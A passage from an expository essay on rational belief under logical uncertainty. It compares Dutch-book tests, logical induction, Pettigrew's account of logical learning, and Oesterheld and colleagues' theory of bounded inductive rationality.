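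The theorem's guarantee is weaker when the share of true sentences doesn't converge, because even a sensible agent can then look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster states that the same very distant digit of pi is even, and each cluster concerns a different digit. If nobody can predict these digits, $0.50 is the right price for every sentence. But each cluster makes up about 90% of the list so far, so the share of true sentences is at least 90% at the end of a true cluster and at most about 10% at the end of a false one. A trader can't profit from these swings unless it can guess whether the next digit is even.

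A second theorem covers sentences from such lists that are spaced far enough apart for a polynomial-time machine to work out whether each is true before the agent has to price the next. On those sentences, the difference between the agent's average price and the share that are true shrinks to zero, even if that share never converges. In the example, these could be one sentence from each of a series of widely separated clusters.

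Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose an agent prices every sentence at $0.80, although the sentences on odd days are always true and those on even days are true 60% of the time. The agent is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the sentences are true overall, but a trader that buys only on odd days makes $0.20 per share. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the weights can come from any polynomial-time rule that depends continuously on the prices. If the agent's average error converges on the sentences such a rule picks out, its limit is zero.

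This is possible because the weights are continuous. A logical inductor's prices for the self-referring sentences approach $0.50, yet every sentence priced below $0.50 is true and every other one is false, as in Oakes's sequence. Sorting them sharply at $0.50 would make the agent look badly miscalibrated, but the prices are so close to $0.50 that no permitted set of weights can reliably separate the true sentences from the false ones.

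### Trusting later prices

Traders also enforce an approximate martingale property. To bet on the agent's expectation of its own later price, a trader needs something like Demski's certificate, which it can build from ten ordinary tickets. Each ticket pays $0.10 if its sentence is true, and the sentences are "the later price is above $0", "the later price is above $0.10", and so on up to $0.90. If the later price is $0.60, six tickets pay, for a total of $0.60. If it is $0.64, seven pay, for a total of $0.70, which is $0.06 too much. Garrabrant and colleagues define expectations with a finer division each day, so the rounding error shrinks to zero.

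Suppose that, for infinitely many n, the agent prices the nth sentence at $0.50 on day n but prices the certificate for day 2n at $0.60. A trader that makes Demski's certificate trade keeps about $0.10 each time. In some open cases the certificate pays the wrong amount, so the trader starts another round only after the deductive process has proved what the price on day 2n was. Because the gap keeps recurring, this trader would exploit the agent.

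That proof also removes the difficulty that Mahtani's test raised for the certificate trade. The difficulty was that a sentence about tomorrow's price could be true on some interpretation even though the agent posted a different price. In logical induction, the sentence describes a program's output, and once the deductive process has proved what that output was, no open case contradicts it.

The radical probabilists' bookie could profit if the agent's price differed from its expected later price on even a single day. Traders can't exploit an agent that has any number of such days, as long as the gap for the nth sentence shrinks to zero as n grows.

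Exact reflection, which requires the agent to agree now with any later price it learns it will post, needs a larger change. Let A be the sentence "the agent's price for this sentence on day 2n is below $0.50". If the agent learns that the later price will be exactly $0.50, it can infer that A is false, so it should price A at $0 now, but exact reflection requires $0.50.

An agent that insisted on exact reflection would lose money here. Suppose that on day n it assigns a 50% chance to the later price being $0.50 or more. Exact reflection then requires it to pay at least $0.25 for a ticket on "A is true and its later price is $0.50 or more". That ticket can never pay out, so a trader can sell the agent one on each day's version of the sentence.

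Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition on the later price with a blurred one. Let w be 0 if the later price of A is at most p and 1 if it is clearly above p, with a gradual rise in between that becomes steeper as n grows. Let 1(A) be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. A logical inductor then satisfies

E_now[1(A) × w] ≥ p × E_now[w],

except for a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly speaking, if we ask the agent how likely A is, given that it will later consider A more than 95% likely, the answer will be at least 95%. This holds even if the agent considers A improbable at the moment.

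The blurring allows the agent to trust its later prices and still handle the self-referring sentence. The agent considers that sentence very unlikely if the sentence's later price is exactly $0.50, but about 50% likely if the price is extremely close to $0.50, because it can't tell which side of $0.50 the price will fall on.

An agent can't use this theorem to decide whether to trust what it will believe after taking a mind-altering pill. The theorem applies to a whole sequence of prices that no permitted trader exploits, and such a sequence remains a logical inductor even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Every theorem in this section could therefore still apply to an agent whose beliefs a pill distorted for a week, although the agent would have good reason to ignore that week's prices.

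## Where the answers still disagree

The same agent can lose to some of the bookies discussed so far and not to others. In the first three columns of the table, an agent loses if the bookie has a Dutch book against it. In the last two, it loses if some bookie of that kind exploits it in the sense of logical induction.

| Agent | Classical bookie | Bookie who knows the update rule | Bookie who knows only present beliefs | Polynomial-time trader | Any computable bookie |
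|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Loses | Loses | Loses | Can lose | Loses |
| Coherent, conditionalizes | Safe | Safe | Safe | Can lose | Loses |
| Coherent, with a known non-Bayesian rule | Safe | Loses | Loses if it is sure of its own rule | Can lose | Loses |
| Coherent, cannot foresee its updates | Safe | Loses, but to inside information | Safe if it satisfies reflection | Can lose | Loses |
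| Logical inductor | Loses | Loses | Loses | Safe | Loses |

The first three columns leave out logical uncertainty for the three coherent agents. The last column assumes that every agent is a program that trades at exactly the prices it posts.

The logical inductor loses in four of the five columns because it is incoherent every day, even though its prices settle at coherent values. The self-referring sentence for day n is provable if the inductor's day-n price for it is below $0.50 and refutable otherwise, so coherence requires a price of $1 in the first case and $0 in the second.

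An agent that conditionalizes is safe from the first three bookies but can lose to a trader, as the Bayesian with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin did. An incoherent agent can lose to the classical bookie but still be safe from every trader if it corrects its mistakes in time. So neither the classical bookie's test nor the traders' test is a stricter version of the other.

If an agent is sure which non-Bayesian rule it will use to update its beliefs, a bookie who sees only its present beliefs can infer the rule from its current prices for bets on its later prices, then exploit the agent. If the agent can't foresee its updates, only a bookie who somehow knows more about the agent than it does can make Lewis's Dutch book against it.

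People still disagree about which column of the table, if any, tests whether an agent is rational. The entries themselves follow from the definitions, so there is little to argue about in them.

### Must the bookie be as ignorant as the agent?

Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right triangle as 4,812 and 7,305 millimetres. It hasn't calculated the third side and prices a ticket on "the third side is longer than 8,750 millimetres" at $0.50. A bookie with a calculator finds that the side is about 8,747 millimetres and sells the agent a ticket.

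A natural rule is that the bookie must know no more than the agent. This excludes the bookie who peeked under the cup, and without some such rule every agent loses. But it's unclear whether the bookie with the calculator breaks the rule, because the agent had both measurements and could have worked out the answer with a pencil in a few minutes.

We might let the bookie use anything the agent could have known. Critics object that this requires a theory of what an agent could have known, which is most of what we wanted from a theory of rational belief. We might instead let the bookie use only what the agent actually knew. That is easier to apply, but it makes the verdict depend on how the agent was designed, and an agent that notices very little can pass the test.

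The complaint also applies to logical induction. It seems fair to hold an agent to the standard of polynomial-time traders because an agent can learn whatever such traders can find out in the long run. We know this because Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that does it, but given that algorithm, it is unclear what the traders add.

The best reason to study traders is that they explain why the algorithm's good features belong together. Convergence, coherence in the limit, calibration and trust in later prices all follow from one condition, so any other algorithm that meets it will share them. Without that condition, these would be separate facts about one very slow program. But this doesn't show that an agent is irrational if traders can exploit it.

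In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani argues that no Dutch book can show this. A Dutch book guarantees a loss, but "guarantees" can be read in many ways. The loss might occur in every metaphysically possible world, in every world where the agent has its actual probabilities, or, as in her earlier test, on every interpretation of the non-logical words. On the metaphysical reading, a bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone who isn't certain that George Orwell was Eric Blair, because the two names belong to one man and he could not have been somebody else.

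She considers several ways to deal with this variety. If we condemn every agent that loses on at least one reading, we condemn everyone who isn't omniscient, because one possible reading counts only the actual world. If we condemn only agents that lose on every reading, we condemn nobody. We could give each reading its own sense of "irrational", but the word would then mean very little. The remaining option is to choose one reading, but she thinks people choose the one that condemns the agents they already considered irrational, so their choice can't persuade anyone who disagreed about those agents.

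The reversals in the table support her, since a Bayesian could pick the column that clears agents who conditionalize and a supporter of logical induction could pick the one that clears logical inductors. But Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, offers a possible reason for choosing a reading, and it doesn't depend on whom the reading condemns. He starts from a rough account of rationality as doing as well as one can with limited resources, judged from one's own limited perspective. A choice is then irrational if some alternative is better in every world that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. This is Hacking's test for Dutch books, but Pettigrew derives it from a principle that also covers choices that don't involve a bookie. A critic can reject the principle, but can't fairly say that Pettigrew chose it to condemn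 particular agents.

### When a calculation is worth its cost

On Hacking's test, an agent could avoid criticism by never thinking about logic at all. Pettigrew answers this with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent has to make a decision and will conditionalize on whatever it learns beforehand. According to its present probabilities, free information can't make its decision worse on average, and will make it better on average if the information might change the agent's mind. If getting the information, for example by doing a calculation, takes time, effort or money, the agent should still get it when the expected improvement outweighs them.

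For example, the agent that gives a probability of 0.10 to a distant digit of pi being a 7 expects to lose at least $0.10 if it has to post a price to a bookie who has computed the digit. If it computes the digit too, it can post the right price and lose nothing, so it should do this if the computation costs less than $0.10. If the ticket paid $1 million, the agent should be willing to spend up to $100,000.

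On this view, losing to a faster bookie shows irrationality if the agent had reason to expect the calculation to be worth the effort. The agent with the triangle fails if the stakes are worth a few minutes of its time. A beginner and an expert may deserve different verdicts on the same theorem, because the proof takes the beginner more effort. The account also explains why an ideal agent with unlimited computing power should know all of logic but needn't know every fact about the world. Such an agent can reason without effort, but it would still have to look under the cup to learn what is there.

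To apply this test, we need to know how much effort the calculation takes and what the agent believes about the bookie, which is far less than a full theory of what the agent could have known. But working out whether a calculation is worthwhile is itself a calculation, and Good's theorem doesn't determine how long the agent should spend on it.

### Refusing to bet with winners

Defenders of ordinary Bayesian probability can argue that faster bookies pose no special problem. An agent that can't finish a calculation can still give probabilities to the possible answers. If a bookie who knows its limits then keeps taking its money, the agent can infer that the bookie knows more than it does and refuse to bet, as it would with a bookie who kept peeking at coins. So they see no fundamental difference between logical and empirical uncertainty, and no need for a separate theory of logical uncertainty.

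A supporter of logical induction can agree with almost all of this. On that view, an agent learns to avoid logical mistakes the way it learns that the sun rises every morning. It refuses some bookies because they have beaten it before, and others because it already knows what is wrong with the offer, such as tickets on A and not-A for $1.20 in total. The classical theory treats all of logic as already known, which is reasonable for an agent with enough computing power. The supporter disagrees with the defender about the axioms of probability. An agent without that power can't satisfy them exactly, so it should avoid the Dutch books that are easy to compute and accept that it may fall for some harder ones.

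Refusing bets also weakens the link between probabilities and prices. Suppose the agent again gives a probability of 0.10 to a 7. It thinks there is an even chance that the bookie has computed the digit, and that otherwise the bookie buys or sells at random. If the bookie asks to buy a ticket, this is evidence for a 7, and conditionalizing on it raises the agent's probability to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.25.

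If the bookie offers to sell one, the agent's probability falls to about 0.04. The agent should therefore sell only for $0.25 or more and buy only for about $0.04 or less, as real dealers do when they suspect that a customer knows something they don't. This is sensible, but the agent no longer has a single price at which it will take either side, and the Dutch-book theorems assume that it does.

Refusing a particular bookie is also the wrong remedy if the agent's own prices are the problem. The agent that prices a ticket on 7 at $0.91, digit after digit, will lose to anyone who sells to it. If it stops trading with one seller, the next can make the same profit, so it needs to change its price. The logical induction algorithm, by contrast, cuts off traders that lose too much, while those that win keep trading and keep moving the prices.

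The defender is right that a record of wins is the same warning to the agent in both cases. But the agent can work out the digit of pi by thinking longer, and it can't learn which side of the coin is up that way. Even this may only be a difference in how much effort the agent needs to find the answer. On Pettigrew's account, doing the calculation and lifting the cup are both ways to get information, and the agent should compare the effort each takes. To show that the difference is fundamental, someone would have to find two sources of information, one logical and one empirical, that are equally reliable and take equal effort to use, but that a limited agent ought to treat differently.

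### An agent that can walk away

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the requirement that the agent post prices. Each day the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward. It could be, for instance, any such rule that a computer can carry out within some time limit.

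The theory sets two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. As those occasions mount up, the total shortfall of the rewards in the tests, compared with the promises, must grow without limit.

Suppose that on day t the agent can take either a known amount x or the binary digit of pi at position 2^t, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. This promise is always correct, so the agent's estimate can fall below x on only finitely many days. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict these digits, they pay about 0.50 on average when it tests this hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49.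 The same argument works for any promise below 0.50.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 1/2. Since the estimates can't exceed the agent's rewards on average, the agent must earn that much. It can only do this by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and taking x when x is above 1/2, except on a vanishing share of days.

A similar argument shows that the agent avoids Dutch books in the long run. Suppose walking away pays 0.5 each day, and accepting a bookie's package of bets always pays 0.3. A hypothesis that recommends walking away and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent's average reward must approach 0.5. The agent may still accept the package occasionally, but the share of days when it does must shrink to zero.

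Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss an offer whose payoff depends on the agent's own choice. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all of logic and always chose the best option would contradict itself. If it knew it was going to take the certain 1/2, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. The agent in the new theory learns to take the certain 1/2, because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

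Every program lost in the last column of the table because a bookie could offer it a bet on a sentence about the program's own price, and the program had to trade at that price. A program that can decline the bet for a known payoff can learn to do so. The bookie's success therefore depends on the rule that forces the program to trade, as well as on the bookie's computing power.

The agent still needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. If these include everything computable within a certain growth rate of running time, no agent with the same growth rate can meet both conditions, except in trivial cases. But the extra computing power it needs can grow arbitrarily slowly. The construction holds a daily auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to choose. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, and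 one that keeps overstating the reward runs out of money.

The freedom to refuse bets has a drawback, because the theory constrains the agent's choices but puts few constraints on its probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version would also imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They report that simply choosing the option with the highest expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails, because it is hard to say what would happen if the agent took an option that it does not take. They conjecture that a logical inductor that randomizes its choices could be used to build an agent that satisfies their theory. A proof would connect the two theories, although they don't think that rationality should require an agent to randomize.

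### What is a long-run guarantee worth today?

Both theories judge an agent by its behavior over an infinite future. A logical inductor may post absurd prices for a million days, and the new agent may accept a million Dutch books, without violating either theory's criterion. Neither criterion helps someone who has to decide today how much to bet on a conjecture. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research directions in AI safety, makes the related complaint that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

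Oesterheld and colleagues defend judging an agent over the long run by saying that no theory can tell us in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent has to learn to treat unpredictable binary digits of pi as even bets, but need not do so from the start. Judging one day's prices has problems too, because the classical test requires the agent to know the answer already, and Hacking's test allows it to post $0.91 for each new decimal digit being a 7.

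An algorithm can have stronger guarantees than the criterion it satisfies requires. The logical induction algorithm limits each trader's winnings, which limits how often the trader can profit from a given mistake. For the $1 copy of the first trader on the list, the limit is $12. If this trader never risks more than $1 and makes at least $0.10 each time it profits from the mistake, it can do so at most 120 times. For traders far down the list, the limits are too high to be useful, so whoever writes the list decides which mistakes the algorithm will correct soon.

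The auction has similar limits. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the hypothesis in position i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n. In total, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than the sum of these allowances, which is about 24 over the first million days. That is a tiny error, since each day's reward can be as high as 1. But the agent can still make a bad choice when its estimate is low, and a good hypothesis needs money before it can influence the agent. The hundredth hypothesis would need more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ days to save enough from its allowance alone to bid 0.5.

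The finite-time objection therefore succeeds against the criteria and partly succeeds against the algorithms. Nobody can answer it in full, because it has been proved that no computable rule can determine how soon a logical inductor will recognize every theorem. That proof doesn't rule out useful limits for a narrow subject, such as digits of pi or the outputs of short programs, with a short list of fast traders. Proving such limits for a program that is practical to run, or recording its losses over a few thousand bets, would answer the objection for that subject.

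### Can a Bayesian be uncertain about logic?

Mathematicians often have opinions about how likely a conjecture is to be true, and these opinions don't obviously mislead them. To a Bayesian, this suggests that ordinary probability already covers logical uncertainty. On this view, an unfinished calculation is like any other part of the world that is too complicated to predict exactly.

The usual objection is that satisfying the axioms takes computation too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* says we can't expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability. It also notes that many theories of limited reasoners, including one that Halpern and Pass proposed in 2011, still have the agent use probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations.

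Pettigrew tries to keep the Bayesian framework by changing the worlds it applies to. Suppose an agent has prices for three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B", but the agent hasn't noticed this yet. As far as it has worked out, all eight combinations of true and false are possible, so any three prices from $0 to $1 pass the test. Once it notices, only four combinations remain, and the price of C must be at least the price of A and at least the price of B, but no more than their sum. If the agent also discovers that A and B can't both be true, the price of C must equal that sum.

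The same approach gives a rule for learning. Suppose the agent has noticed what C says and prices A at 1/4, B at 2/3 and C at 3/4. It is about to finish a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. It has never considered the sentence "A and B", but its prices imply a probability for it of

1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6.

If it finds that they are not both true, it subtracts this 1/6 from each price and divides the result by 5/6, which gives new prices of $0.10 for A, $0.60 for B and $0.70 for C. Pettigrew proves that a bookie who knows the agent's plan can make a Dutch book against it unless the plan amounts to conditionalizing some assignment of probabilities to the open worlds in this way. Lewis's argument therefore extends to logical discoveries, provided the agent can list the possible results of its calculation and plan a response to each. In Demski's example, the person who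 reads a surprising proof that P = NP has no such plan.

This has two difficulties as a complete theory. The first is that following it may still take a great deal of computing. The rule requires an agent to be certain of any sentence that is true in every world the agent has left. Pettigrew thinks this is not too demanding, because an agent can't rule out all the worlds in which a sentence is false without realizing it, but Sudoku seems to be a counterexample. Someone who has read the rules and the printed numbers seems to have ruled out every arrangement that breaks any of them. A proper puzzle has only one arrangement left, so they should be certain of every square before they start solving it. Pettigrew could reply that they haven't ruled out the other arrangements until they have worked through them, but he would then need a different account of what a person rules out by learning a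 rule.

The other difficulty is that the theory permits too much. An agent may keep charging $0.91 for a bet that the next digit of pi is a 7, however many digits it computes, as long as its initial probabilities treat the digits as unrelated. A Bayesian can also require sensible initial probabilities, for instance ones that let the agent learn from the digits it has already seen. That would work for pi, just as adding "the coin is fair" worked for the coin. Logical induction requires the agent to learn from any pattern that a polynomial-time trader can exploit, without a separate assumption for each pattern.

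A Bayesian could settle the matter by describing a program that starts with one set of probabilities, changes them only by conditionalizing on what it has computed, and is safe from every polynomial-time trader. A proof that no such program exists would settle it against the Bayesian. Either result would need an exact definition of which worlds the program treats as open each day, because a program that had to check every remaining world for contradictions would face the Sudoku problem again.
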